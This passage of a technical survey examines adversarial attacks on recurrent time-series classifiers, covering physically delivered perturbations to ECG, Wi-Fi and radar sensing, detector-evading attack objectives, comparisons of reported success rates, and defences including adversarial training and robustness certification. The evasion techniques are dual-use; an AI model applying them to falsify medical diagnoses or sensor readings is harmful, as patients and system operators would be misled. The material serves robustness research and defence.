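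Radar can be manipulated in a similar way. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) describes MetaWave, an earlier attack in which passive tags change radar echoes so that false vehicles appear or real obstacles vanish. MetaWave falsified angle, speed and distance with over 90% success, but the attacker needed detailed knowledge of the scene. This success rate is for falsifying measurements of objects, so it is not direct evidence about recurrent classifiers.

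### Perturbations built to survive delivery

If attackers cannot control the timing or filtering, they can prepare for many possibilities at once. Instead of optimising a perturbation for one window, they optimise its average effect:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{X,\,s}\left[\, \ell\big(X + \mathrm{shift}_s(F(\delta)),\, \tilde{y}\big) \right]$$

A universal perturbation works on many different inputs, so the attacker can compute it in advance and needs no access to the signal during the attack. At each step of the computation, the attacker draws a random training window $X$ and a random delay $s$, passes the perturbation through a filter $F$ like the device's own, and computes the gradient of the loss for the desired label $\tilde{y}$.

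In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) measured how training with random delays affects a perturbation that plays in a loop, with a tenth of the power of the speech it disturbs. Without the delays, the perturbation changed 35% of a convolutional network's correct labels if it started at exactly the right moment, and under 15% if it started at any other. With them, it changed between about 30% and 37% whatever the timing. They also restricted the perturbation to frequencies present in normal speech. Its success rate then stayed at 32% or more under strong filtering, while the rates for FGSM and an ordinary universal perturbation fell from 40% to below 20%.

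That restriction weakened the attack on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, the only recurrent network Coda and colleagues tried. The perturbation, computed on the convolutional network and then amplified, spoiled 50.5% of the transcripts that had been correct, compared with 48.3% for random noise of the same power. A version with a looser frequency limit spoiled 73.6%. The researchers added all these perturbations digitally.

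Attack success drops much more in hardware. *ECGadv* reported that, in simulation, heart-signal perturbations trained with random shifts and filtering succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on recordings they were not computed from. Those perturbations covered the full 30 seconds and had to exceed a minimum size. For most target labels, success dropped considerably when the perturbation covered less of the recording.

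In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), Ono, Sugawara and colleagues built a device that adds short perturbations to the signal from a volunteer's chest electrode. The perturbations were meant to make a convolutional network label normal heartbeats as one of two kinds of irregular beat. In simulation, the two perturbations succeeded 65.4% and 56.2% of the time. In the hardware test, 40 injections produced about five extra irregular beats of the first kind and three of the second, or roughly 12% and 8%. Ono and colleagues suspect the drop came from noise in the hardware and errors in matching the perturbation to the length of each heartbeat. The device first monitored the heartbeat for five seconds to match its rhythm, which an attacker using sound from across a room could not easily do.

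In *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed one perturbation to disrupt several Wi-Fi sensing applications despite timing errors and distortion on the way to the receiver. They report that it reduced accuracy by 79.6% in activity recognition and 65.2% in breathing monitoring. One of the models they studied, the gesture recogniser Widar3, combines convolutional and recurrent layers, so its result would not isolate the effect of recurrence.

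The best measurement on a recurrent model comes from *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025). They attacked a bidirectional LSTM that recognises activities, first with arbitrary changes and then with changes that a radio channel could plausibly produce. The plausible changes had to vary smoothly over time and across neighbouring frequencies, and preserve the correlations between the antennas' signals. These constraints lowered the attack's success rate from 98.4% to 30.3% and made each perturbation take four times as long to compute.

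They also tested universal perturbations with a tenth of the signal's power, but for each model they report only the mean and standard deviation of two success rates, one with the constraints and one without. For the bidirectional LSTM on recordings from homes and offices, these imply success rates of about 90% without the constraints and 40% with them. The 40% was the highest constrained rate among the five models on that dataset. On laboratory recordings, the implied rates for the bidirectional LSTM were about 74% without the constraints and 19% with them.

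One perturbation for all recordings reached 40%, which is odd because perturbations tailored to each recording reached only 30.3%. Their budgets may have differed. If they were similar, the tailored attack must have missed harmful changes that the universal one found, and part of the fall from 98.4% reflects a poorer search. The attack repeats the smoothing after every step, which could easily disrupt the search. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also added the changes to digital measurements rather than transmitting them, so even the constrained rates only approximate those of a physical attack.

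### Would an attacker bother with small changes?

Someone who can inject a signal this precisely could play back a recording instead. The attack by Kortz and colleagues needs no knowledge of the classifier, because its gradients come from a learned model of how the panel affects the radio channel. Kortz and colleagues point out that a perfect copy would deceive even an ideal classifier, since the measurement matches the false event. An attacker with access to the wristband's software could replace a window of walking with a recorded window of sitting. A wearer who earns a discount for walking could fake this by swinging an arm. On this view, few attackers need adversarial perturbations. The stakes may also be low. Schneier (2017), in *Acoustic Attack Against Accelerometers*, considers false readings no great concern for fitness trackers, but expects them to become critical as devices start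 to act on their own decisions.

The opposing argument is that a small change keeps most of the genuine signal and so passes checks that a replacement would fail. *ECGadv* makes this argument for heart recordings, which are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so a system that compares each new recording with the patient's earlier ones could reject a stranger's. In a test, three cardiologists all gave the altered recordings the same diagnosis as the originals and attributed the small disturbances to the instrument.

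However, that test used perturbations added to stored files, not the larger ones meant for live injection. Ono and colleagues concede that a specialist who looked at their injected signals would become suspicious. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) argues more generally that people easily notice changes to a plotted curve, especially changes that affect the whole series.

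The fingerprint argument also doesn't cover replays of the patient's own old recordings. A patient who wants to hide an irregular heartbeat could replay a normal recording of the same heart, which would pass the comparison. Someone who wants a healthy patient to appear ill usually has no abnormal recording of that patient to replay, so a perturbation is more useful. A perturbation is also more useful when the signal has to match other things happening at the same time. The Wi-Fi replay depends on nobody moving in the room, and an old heart recording would not match a second sensor's measurement of the patient's current pulse.

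People with a motive to falsify a diagnosis may already have physical access to the device. Ono and colleagues suggest that attackers could be patients who want to avoid the cost of treatment, hospital staff who want to bill for unnecessary procedures, or manufacturers who could build the attack into the product. The parts for the device they built themselves were cheap and easy to buy. But their perturbations also required the classifier's weights, which patients are unlikely to have, so Ono and colleagues consider hospital staff with inside knowledge of the system the most plausible attackers.

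## Can the reported rates be compared, and are recurrent networks harder to fool?

The table lists the main success rates, from 11% to 100%, that researchers have reported for attacks on recurrent networks. It leaves out attacks on speech recognisers, for which researchers counted wrong words or transcripts instead of wrong labels.

| Study and victim | Data | Access | Goal | Budget and scale | Unit counted | Success rate |
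|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, LSTM | Film reviews | White-box | The other of two labels | No limit; about 9 of 71 words | Training review | 100% |
| Deka and colleagues, GRU | Six activities | White-box | Any wrong label | 0.15 per value | Test window | 21% to 100%, by activity |
| Wang and colleagues, LSTM | Ten UCR datasets | White-box (PGD) | Any wrong label | 0.3, whatever the data's range | Any test series | 77% |
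| Wang and colleagues, LSTM | Ten UCR datasets | Grey-box (TSFool) | Any wrong label | No fixed limit; 4.6% of input range on average | Variant of a selected series | 88% |
| Ding and colleagues, LSTM | Hand gestures | White-box (PGD) | One chosen label of seven | 0.3 | Test series | 21.6% |
| Ding and colleagues, LSTM | Hand gestures | Black-box (BlackTreeS) | One chosen label of seven | 0.3 per update | Test series | 27.3% |
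| Baronov and colleagues, LSTM | PowerCons | White-box (iterative FGSM) | Any change of label | 0.3 to 0.4, normalised data | Test series | 11.3% |
| Joe and colleagues, LSTM | Hospital mortality | White-box, live | A chosen label at each step | 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Time step | 85% |
| Joe and colleagues, LSTM | 22 walkers | White-box, live | A chosen label at each step | 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Time step | 34% |
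| Sun and colleagues, LSTM | Hospital records | White-box | "Deceased" | 0.15 of the range, in 3% of entries | Correctly classified survivor | Over 50% |
| Longari and colleagues, small LSTM | Random car messages | White-box | No alarm | No fixed limit; 0.79 of the range on average | Harmful message | Detection falls from 89% to 29% |
| Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, bidirectional LSTM | Wi-Fi activities | White-box | Wrong label | Only changes a radio channel could produce | Recording | 30.3% (98.4% without this limit) |
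| Tamura and colleagues, bidirectional LSTM | Handwritten digits | Transfer | Any wrong label | Inserted and deleted points, no size limit | Correctly classified digit | At least 29% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, LSTM | Malware | Transfer | "Harmless" | Discrete symbols, no ε | Malware sample | 99.99% |
| Shen and colleagues, mostly LSTM hybrids | Four kinds of recording | Black-box | A wrong label | At most 2,000 queries | Series and wrong label | 76% |

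No two rows from different studies agree in every column before the last.

### What the percentages count

The attacker's goal alone can change the success rate from almost zero to 100%. With the same perturbation limit of 0.15, Deka and colleagues got standing classified as sitting every time but almost never got another activity classified as lying down. Athalye and colleagues call targeted attacks strictly harder than untargeted ones. They prefer to measure targeted attacks on images with many similar classes, where mistaking a German shepherd for a Dobermann means little. They add that untargeted attacks are harder for a defender to rule out.

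Targeted and untargeted success rates can't be reliably converted into each other. On UWave, the hand gesture data, PGD made the LSTM predict the chosen label for 21.6% of series. If Ding and colleagues chose the targets at random, PGD could reach about 1.5 of the seven wrong labels per series on average. If it could reach all seven on 21.6% of the series and none on the rest, the untargeted rate would also be 21.6%. If it could reach one or two on every series, the untargeted rate would be 100%. If success on each label were independent, the untargeted rate would be 82%. The low targeted rate therefore doesn't show that the LSTM usually kept the right label.

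Studies also differ on inputs that the network mislabels without an attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, note that many papers count only inputs that the network originally got right, while others count any change of label. The LSTM that Wang and colleagues trained on two-label heartbeat data got 74 of 100 test series right. Here is how two extreme attacks would score on it:

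| What counts as a success | Attack that changes nothing | Attack that flips every label |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, wrong after (of 74) | 0% | 100% |
| Label changed (of 100) | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong afterwards (of 100) | 26% | 74% |

Baronov and colleagues use the definition in the middle row, which also counts an attack as successful when it corrects a classifier's mistake. The figures from Wang and colleagues for attacks other than TSFool are consistent with the definition in the bottom row. The same perfect attack could therefore score 74% in one paper and 100% in another.

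The reported rates also depend on which inputs were attacked and which units were counted. The film reviews came from the LSTM's own training data, and TSFool picks the series it attacks. A rate per time step doesn't show how many sequences the attacker controlled.

Some comparisons also give one attack more chances than another. Baronov and colleagues report the best result among generators with several different architectures, but FGSM has no generator to vary. Sokerin and colleagues try many attack settings and report the best iteration.

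The same $\varepsilon$ can also allow very different changes when datasets are scaled differently. On two of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, FGSM with a budget of 0.3 changed the series by 8% and 72% of the input range. Baronov and colleagues say only that they normalised their datasets, which could mean scaling them to a fixed range or standardising them.

### Seventeen successes against twenty-four

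Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that BlackTreeS raised the success rate against the LSTM from 19.3% to 27.3%. UWave had 88 test series, so the rise is from 17 successes to 24. With so few series, luck plays a large part. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result. For a rate $\hat{p}$ measured on $n$ series, a common formula (Wilson's) is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

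| Attack and victim | Successes out of 88 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM on the LSTM | 17 | 19.3% | 12% to 29% |
| BlackTreeS on the LSTM | 24 | 27.3% | 19% to 37% |
| PGD on the LSTM | 19 | 21.6% | 14% to 31% |
| PGD on the CNN | 51 | 58.0% | 48% to 68% |

The two black-box attacks ran on the same series, so the strength of the evidence for a difference between them depends on how many successes they shared, and the paper gives only the totals. Treating the runs as separate samples would give an interval of −4 to +20 percentage points for the difference in success rates. If BlackTreeS succeeded on the same 17 series as AutoZOOM and on seven more, two equally good attacks would produce a split that uneven only once in 64 times. If they shared only five successes, BlackTreeS alone succeeded on 19 series and AutoZOOM alone on 12, and equally good attacks would differ by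 at least that much more than a quarter of the time.

BlackTreeS also had seven more successes on the bidirectional network, three more on the temporal convolutional network and six more on DynamicConv, and it tied on the CNN. It is probably the better attack, but its true advantage on the LSTM could be anywhere from close to zero to more than twice the reported eight points. None of these intervals accounts for retraining either, so a second LSTM with different starting weights might give a different rate.

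### Recurrent networks against other architectures

On UWave, the CNN was easier to fool than the LSTM, and chance does not explain the gap. PGD's success rate was 36 percentage points higher against the CNN, with an interval of 23 to 50 points, and the other six attacks also did better against it.

GENADA, the generator attack that Baronov and colleagues published in August 2026, allows a second comparison. The versions compared here learned from the victim's gradients. In the iterative version, the generator runs several times in a row, each time on the series it has just changed, and each pass may use only its share of the budget. To save memory, training at first sends gradients through only the last three passes, then adds one more per epoch. The victims were an LSTM, a residual convolutional network (ResCNN) and PatchTST, a Transformer that reads the series in short segments. These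 are the shares of labels that changed:

| Dataset | Attack | LSTM | ResCNN | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | FGSM | 36.1% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| | Iterative FGSM | 11.3% | 88.7% | 67.4% |
| | GENADA | 18.5% | 45.6% | 66.1% |
| | Iterative GENADA | 67.4% | 74.4% | 57.2% |
| GunPoint | FGSM | 53.3% | 6.4% | 87.6% |
| | Iterative FGSM | 82.0% | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| | GENADA | 71.3% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
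| | Iterative GENADA | 77.3% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| Strawberry | FGSM | 82.4% | 22.7% | 62.9% |
| | Iterative FGSM | 87.3% | 96.9% | 89.3% |
| | GENADA | 78.9% | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| | Iterative GENADA | 75.7% | 53.0% | 90.0% |

The networks' robustness ranking depends on the attack. The convolutional network is by far the most robust to FGSM on GunPoint, but iterative FGSM changed almost all of its labels on that dataset. The LSTM is the most robust to iterative FGSM on every dataset.

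A fairer comparison uses the strongest attack against each network. On PowerCons, the rates are then 67.4% for both the LSTM and PatchTST, and 88.7% for ResCNN. The LSTM's lead over ResCNN shrinks from 77 points under iterative FGSM to 21, and its lead over PatchTST disappears. On the other two datasets, the LSTM stays ahead by 8 to 17 points. This is modest evidence that these LSTMs were harder to fool. But the results table omits the networks' accuracy without an attack, and a network that gave every series the same label would be impossible to fool by this measure. The budgets also ranged from 0.3 to 0.4, with no indication of which applied where.

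Sokerin and colleagues compared four architectures, but their detailed results are not success rates. They score each attack by

$$S = \frac{2CE}{C + E},$$

where $E$ measures how badly the attack damages the classifier and $C$ how badly it fools a detector. Plain iterative FGSM averaged 0.861 for $E$ but only 0.239 for $C$. On Strawberry, it scored 0.0 against the recurrent network, which could easily mean that it changed many labels and the detector caught every attempt.

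Across the six datasets, the main concealed attack scored an average of 0.63 against the recurrent network, 0.80 against ResCNN, 0.84 against the state-space model S4 and 0.87 against PatchTST, so the recurrent network was the hardest to attack without detection. But each detector had the same architecture as its victim model, so recurrent networks may just be better detectors. The choice of attack also mattered. On PowerCons, a variant that combines the gradients of the classifier and the detector, instead of adding their losses, beat the main attack against the recurrent network but did poorly against the other three models.

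Other results suggest that recurrent networks are not harder to fool. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes attacked five models with realistic universal perturbations, and the bidirectional LSTM was the easiest to fool on recordings from homes and offices. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary ZOO did better on several of the LSTM hybrids than on the purely convolutional network. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021), a study of radar-based activity recognition, found a CNN-LSTM hybrid neither significantly more nor less robust than fully convolutional networks. Perturbations computed on the convolutional networks fooled the hybrid without any extra effort.

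### Why an attack can fail

A low success rate has several possible explanations, and only one of them is good news for the network's owner.

| Explanation | What is happening | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| True stability | No harmful change exists within the budget | Every attack fails, however well tuned |
| Vanishing gradients | Harmful changes exist, but tiny steps have almost no effect | Larger trial steps or label-only searches do better |
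| Steep nonlinearity | The gradient is large but changes direction within a short distance | Smaller steps do better |
| Weak attack | The search stops too early or has unsuitable settings | More iterations, restarts or other settings do better |

Ding and colleagues favour the steepness explanation, but their own measurements suggest that the recurrent network's output was flatter than the CNN's on average. When an attacker changes all the readings at once, the error in each estimated derivative comes from the other readings, so it grows in proportion to the whole gradient. This error was 0.138 for the bidirectional recurrent network and 0.891 for the CNN. If both estimates used the same number of random directions, the CNN's gradients were about six times as large.

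A flat output may mean that the network is stable, or that harmful changes lie further away than a small step can reveal. The black-box attacks on UWave could not show which was true, because SPSA, AutoZOOM and BlackTreeS all measure the effect of small trial changes and therefore fail, as PGD does, where the output is flat. A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump would have been a better test.

The detection results also raise doubts about the white-box attacks. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ should move all 945 readings by 0.3, which gives an $L_2$ norm of 9.2. That is over a hundred times the 0.08 that Ding and colleagues found necessary to evade their autoencoder, so the autoencoder should have detected nearly every series. It detected 95.5% when the attack targeted the CNN but only 37.5% when it targeted the LSTM. Most of the LSTM's series had probably hardly changed, either because the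 gradients were exactly zero or because the attack did not move each reading by the full 0.3. Either way, FGSM's low success rate is weak evidence about the LSTM's stability.

### Signs that the attacks were weak

An attack without access to a model's gradients should almost never beat one that uses them. When it does, Carlini and colleagues consider it strong evidence of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) applies the same test by checking whether FGSM and PGD both beat SPSA, a black-box attack.

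UWave fails this test, most clearly on the CNN, which was supposed to have well-behaved gradients. On that network, BlackTreeS had 88 successes and SPSA had 87, compared with 51 for PGD. On the LSTM, BlackTreeS beat PGD by 24 successes to 19, a difference that could be luck. Poor settings for PGD throughout the experiment would explain these results better than a problem specific to recurrent networks.

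Unequal budgets are another possible explanation, since BlackTreeS as printed limits each update but not the total change. With a step size of 1, five updates could move a reading by 1.5 instead of 0.3. The detection results suggest that this rarely happened. The autoencoder failed to detect BlackTreeS's changes to 83 of the CNN's 88 series. If the threshold of 0.08 held, no reading in those series moved by more than 0.08, which is within PGD's budget. In that case, PGD succeeded on only 51 series and missed harmful changes on at least 32 others. By the same reasoning, at least 18 of the 24 successes on the LSTM stayed within the budget.

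The results for the LSTMs that Wang and colleagues trained call for similar caution. On ProximalPhalanxOutlineCorrect, a set of bone outlines, PGD changed the series by 33% of the input range and left the LSTM with 176 wrong labels out of 291. HopSkipJump, which sees only labels, produced 229 wrong labels with changes of 1.6%. PGD, the gradient attack, therefore missed many small changes that cause errors.

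A flaw in common software may have contributed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that the versions of PGD in four popular libraries return the last point of the search even if that point fails and an earlier one succeeded. One of the four is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Wang and colleagues used. Returning the best point found would fix this.

A time limit can also produce a low success rate that looks like robustness. In one black-box scenario in the radar study, attacks computed on the hybrid network had a low success rate because the network's many parameters slowed each step and the search ran out of time.

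A claim that recurrence protects a network is a claim about a defence, so it should pass the tests that defences have to pass. *Position* (2025), an essay on adversarial machine learning, argues that weak evaluations have often held up progress even on small perturbations. Carlini and colleagues list checks that would expose many of the problems described here, though they warn against following the list mechanically:

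- report the model's accuracy without an attack
- plot the success rate against the budget until it reaches 100%
- double the number of iterations and check that the success rate doesn't rise
- include an attack without gradients and one that uses only labels
- count, for each input, whether any of the attacks succeeded

The last check could considerably raise the attack success rate on UWave. Against the LSTM, PGD succeeded on 19 series and BlackTreeS on 24. An attacker who tried both would succeed on between 27% of series, if all of PGD's successes were among the 24, and 49%, if there was no overlap.

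### State-space models and other newer networks

State-space models also carry a state from one step to the next, which makes them the closest modern relatives of an LSTM. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, compared five designs at the same budget. The models read each image as a sequence, and on handwritten digits this gave 784 steps of one pixel each. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and ordinary training, the models' accuracy was:

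| Model | No attack | PGD, ten steps | Auto-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 99.16% | 4.57% | 0.07% |
| DSS | 99.38% | 7.34% | 0.23% |
| S5 | 98.98% | 3.66% | 0.29% |
| Mega | 99.34% | 9.54% | 0.25% |
| Mamba | 98.93% | 25.53% | 0.09% |

Mamba looks much more robust than the other models under PGD, but this advantage disappears under the stronger Auto-Attack. Qi and colleagues suggest that Mamba's flexible parameters and Mega's attention mechanism help a little against adversarial inputs. They also chose the version of each model that did best under PGD, which inflates the PGD results. The comparison includes no LSTM, so it cannot show whether state-space models are easier to fool than LSTMs. It does show that a difference between architectures under a ten-step attack can disappear under a stronger one. The GENADA comparison also used a ten-step attack, iterative FGSM.

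The methods for attacking an LSTM carry over to these models, since an attacker can unroll and differentiate them in the same way. The obstacles are partly different. The recurrence inside S4 is linear with fixed matrices, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, so a perturbation changes the final state by

$$\Delta h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{T-t} B\, \delta_t.$$

The original signal doesn't appear in this sum. An early change can still fade if $A$ shrinks it, but the recurrence has no gates that can saturate, and the gradient through it is as accurate for a large change as for a small one. Only the nonlinear layers between the recurrences can make the attacker's gradient misleading.

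Mamba is closer to an LSTM than S4 is, because its step size and some of its matrices depend on the current input. A perturbation therefore alters both the state and the rule that updates it. In their analysis, Qi and colleagues find that fixed parameters limit the output error, while input-dependent parameters can make it explode. Findings about misleading gradients in LSTMs are thus more likely to apply to Mamba than to S4, but attack success rates measured on LSTMs don't transfer to either model.

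There is also no good evidence that Mamba is more fragile than a Transformer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) reports that FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raised Mamba's average squared error 17-fold, from 0.00184 to 0.03138, and a Transformer's from 0.00183 to 0.00341. Neither model had any meaningful skill at predicting the financial values it was tested on, so the study does not rank them.

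## What do defences and robustness proofs achieve?

Developers can try to make a network harder to fool, or try to detect attacked signals before anyone acts on the label. Neither approach rules out a stronger attack, but a robustness certificate proves that no change up to a stated size alters the label of a given input. For recurrent networks, researchers have mostly obtained such proofs for small changes and short sequences.

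### Training on attacked series

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked series. This is a nested optimisation problem, with $\theta$ for the network's weights:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X, y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \ell_\theta(X + \delta, y) \right]$$

The attacker's inner problem is to find the most harmful perturbation, and the developer's outer problem is to adjust the weights so that this perturbation does less harm. Developers usually use PGD for the inner problem, and with ten iterations a training step takes about eleven times as much computation.

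In the three-step network from earlier, the inner search at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ finds the series (0.2, −0.2, 0), which gives $h_3 = -0.034$ and the wrong label. The outer step raises the recurrent weight because that raises $h_3$. Once the weight rises from 0.8 to 1.1, the same series gives $h_3 = 0.019$ and the correct label. The network now relies more on the first reading. It also passes on more of any change in its state, so other series may have become easier to attack.

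Adversarial training depends on how well its inner search finds harmful perturbations. If the gradients are misleading, the network learns to resist only the perturbations that PGD finds. For the LSTM that Baronov and colleagues trained on PowerCons, iterative FGSM missed most of the harmful perturbations, so adversarial training with that attack would have used mostly harmless examples.

Adversarial training is also slow. In *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025), it took about 22 times as long as ordinary training for one model and 38 times as long for another. One of the two was ResNet18, a convolutional network. A defence that trained on randomly altered series took less than a third as long as adversarial training and resisted most attacks better. Distillation, in which a second network learns from the first one's output probabilities,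 worked well against C&W and SWAP but less well against FGSM and PGD, so testing it against only the first two attacks would have overestimated its robustness.

Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on normal inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares image classifiers on ImageNet, where robust models labelled 50% to 84% of unaltered images correctly and the best ordinary model about 94%. The loss of accuracy can be smaller for signals. Fink and colleagues fine-tuned their convolutional network for collimator alignment on PGD examples, and its accuracy under attack rose by 4.7 to 18.6 percentage points. Accuracy on normal data also rose by 0.4 points, probably because they had little training data and the attacked series served as extra examples. These gains may not carry over to an LSTM, whose gradients can be much less useful for finding attacks.

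### Detecting attacks by reconstruction error

An autoencoder $A$ used as a detector, like the one in the BlackTreeS tests, raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold:

$$R(X) = \|X - A(X)\| > \tau$$

Raising the threshold $\tau$ reduces false alarms but lets more attacks go undetected. A wristband that classifies consecutive 2.56-second windows processes 33,750 windows a day. If 1% of normal windows exceed the threshold, it raises about 340 false alarms a day.

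An attacker who knows the autoencoder can include it in the attack, because it is also a network with gradients:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \; \ell(X + \delta, y) - \alpha R(X + \delta)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. The concealed attack of Sokerin and colleagues has the same structure but uses a discriminator instead of the reconstruction error.

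An attacker who knows about the detector must still keep the changes small enough to escape it. In tests by Ding and colleagues, doing so against the autoencoder cut one attack's success rate by more than half, but BlackTreeS, which changes only a few readings, usually escaped detection anyway. The same detector can therefore look excellent or nearly useless, depending on the attack.

Other defences try to hide or distort the gradients. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, point out that attackers have already bypassed such defences and can also adapt to distillation if they know it is being used. This history is the main argument for proofs, which also hold against attacks not yet invented.

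### Proving a label safe with intervals

The simplest proof follows a range of values through the network instead of a single value. For the three-step network

$$h_t = \tanh(0.8\, h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad x = (0.3, -0.1, 0.1),$$

a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ gives these ranges:

| Step | Reading | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.245 to 0.336 |
| 2 | −0.15 to −0.05 | 0.046 to 0.216 |
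| 3 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.086 to 0.312 |

The lowest possible state at each step comes from the lowest reading and the lowest previous state. A few calculations therefore show that the final state stays above about 0.086, and the label stays positive, for all of the infinitely many perturbations the attacker could choose.

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lower bound is about −0.034, so the proof fails. This is the correct result, because FGSM reached exactly that value and flipped the label. Repeating the calculation with different budgets shows that the proof works up to just over 0.086 (the match with the bound above is a coincidence). An attack exists for any larger budget.

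The intervals are exact here because each reading enters the calculation by only one path. Real networks are rarely that simple.

### Where intervals become loose

Suppose two units read the same input $x$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the network's output is their difference:

$$u = \tanh(x), \qquad v = \tanh(0.5x), \qquad \text{output} = u - v$$

The first unit lies between 0.100 and 0.291, and the second between 0.050 and 0.149. The output is always between 0.050 and 0.142, but subtracting the intervals gives a wider range, from −0.049 to 0.241, which does not rule out a negative output. The lower bound of −0.049 combines $x = 0.1$ in the first unit with $x = 0.3$ in the second, which cannot happen because both units receive the same $x$.

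In an LSTM, every reading enters three gates and a candidate, and the network then multiplies and adds the results. The same mistake occurs at every step, and the recurrence can amplify it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give a simple linear example with two state entries:

$$h_t = 0.6 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} x_t, \qquad |x_t| \leq \varepsilon$$

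The matrix rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length. The true state therefore never gets further than about $4.7\varepsilon$ from zero. But intervals describe a square with upright sides, and a larger upright square is needed to contain a rotated one. The square's sides grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, and the bound on each entry after $t$ steps is

$$2.5\,\varepsilon\,(1.2^t - 1).$$

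This is $13\varepsilon$ after 10 steps and about $34$ billion times $\varepsilon$ after 128 steps, the length of the wristband's window. The error in the bound keeps growing even though the perturbation's effect on the network fades.

Xie and Alanwar found the same problem in LSTMs and GRUs trained on film reviews. They used intervals to find the largest change to a single word's numerical representation that they could prove harmless. For a word 16 positions from the end, this change was typically less than a thousandth as large as for the last word. At 128 positions, they could not prove any change harmless in any review. The networks typically reduced the effect of small changes over time, but the interval calculation enlarged it by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word.

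### Linear bounds on gate products

The subtraction problem disappears if the bounds remember which input they depend on. For $x$ between 0.1 and 0.3, straight lines can bound the two units:

$$\tanh(x) \geq 0.958x + 0.003, \qquad \tanh(0.5x) \leq 0.495x + 0.001$$

Subtracting the lines gives $u - v \geq 0.463x + 0.002$, which is at least 0.048. This bound is close to the true minimum of 0.050 and proves that the output is positive.

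A product of two varying quantities needs a plane instead of a line. Suppose that an LSTM's forget gate is $\sigma(r)$ and the cell state it multiplies is $z = 1 - r$, where $r$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The gate then lies between 0.378 and 0.622 and the cell state between 0.5 and 1.5, so intervals allow a product as low as 0.189. For all these values,

$$\sigma(r)\, z \geq 0.377z + 0.118r + 0.058.$$

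Substituting $z = 1 - r$ gives $0.435 - 0.259r$, which is never below 0.305. The true minimum is 0.311. The plane works better because it accounts for the gate being most open when the cell state is smallest.

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, applied this idea to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, and describe their method as the first with guarantees for such networks. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each nonlinear step with a line or plane, until the scores depend linearly on the readings. If the result for the difference between the true label's score and another label's score is $b + \sum_t a_t^\top x_t$, the lowest value within an $L_\infty$ budget is

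$$b + \sum_t a_t^\top x_t - \varepsilon \sum_t \|a_t\|_1,$$

where $\|a_t\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. If this is positive for every wrong label, the input is safe. Since the planes themselves depend on $\varepsilon$, the method searches for the largest budget that still gives a positive result.

Finding good planes takes most of the time. Ko and colleagues use gradient descent for each one. The PROVER system, which Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, finds a lower plane in three steps:

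1. It picks 100 random points in the rectangle of possible values and calculates the product at each.
2. It solves a small linear programme for the plane that lies below the product at all these points and as close to it as possible.
3. It calculates where the product dips furthest below the plane, and lowers the plane by that amount, so that the bound also holds between the points.

The plane that fits one product best doesn't always give the strongest overall proof, so PROVER also computes four others, each fitting best in one triangular part of the rectangle but still valid across all of it. It then uses gradient descent to find the mixture of the five planes that gives the strongest final bound. A poor mixture can make the proof fail, but any proof that succeeds is correct because a weighted average of valid bounds is also valid.

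Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, choose the upper and lower planes together. Their system, DeepPrism, minimises a combination of the planes' tilt and the volume between them. It can also divide the rectangle into up to 16 parts.

In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) split the proof into cases if the first attempt fails. They select a unit whose input could be negative or positive, tighten the bounds for each case separately, and try to prove robustness in both. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, they choose the dividing point that leaves the smallest gap between the bounds. Ten splits can produce 1,024 cases, so they split only a few influential units. They start with the earliest because a tighter bound at an early step tightens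 the bounds at all later steps.

### What the verifiers have certified

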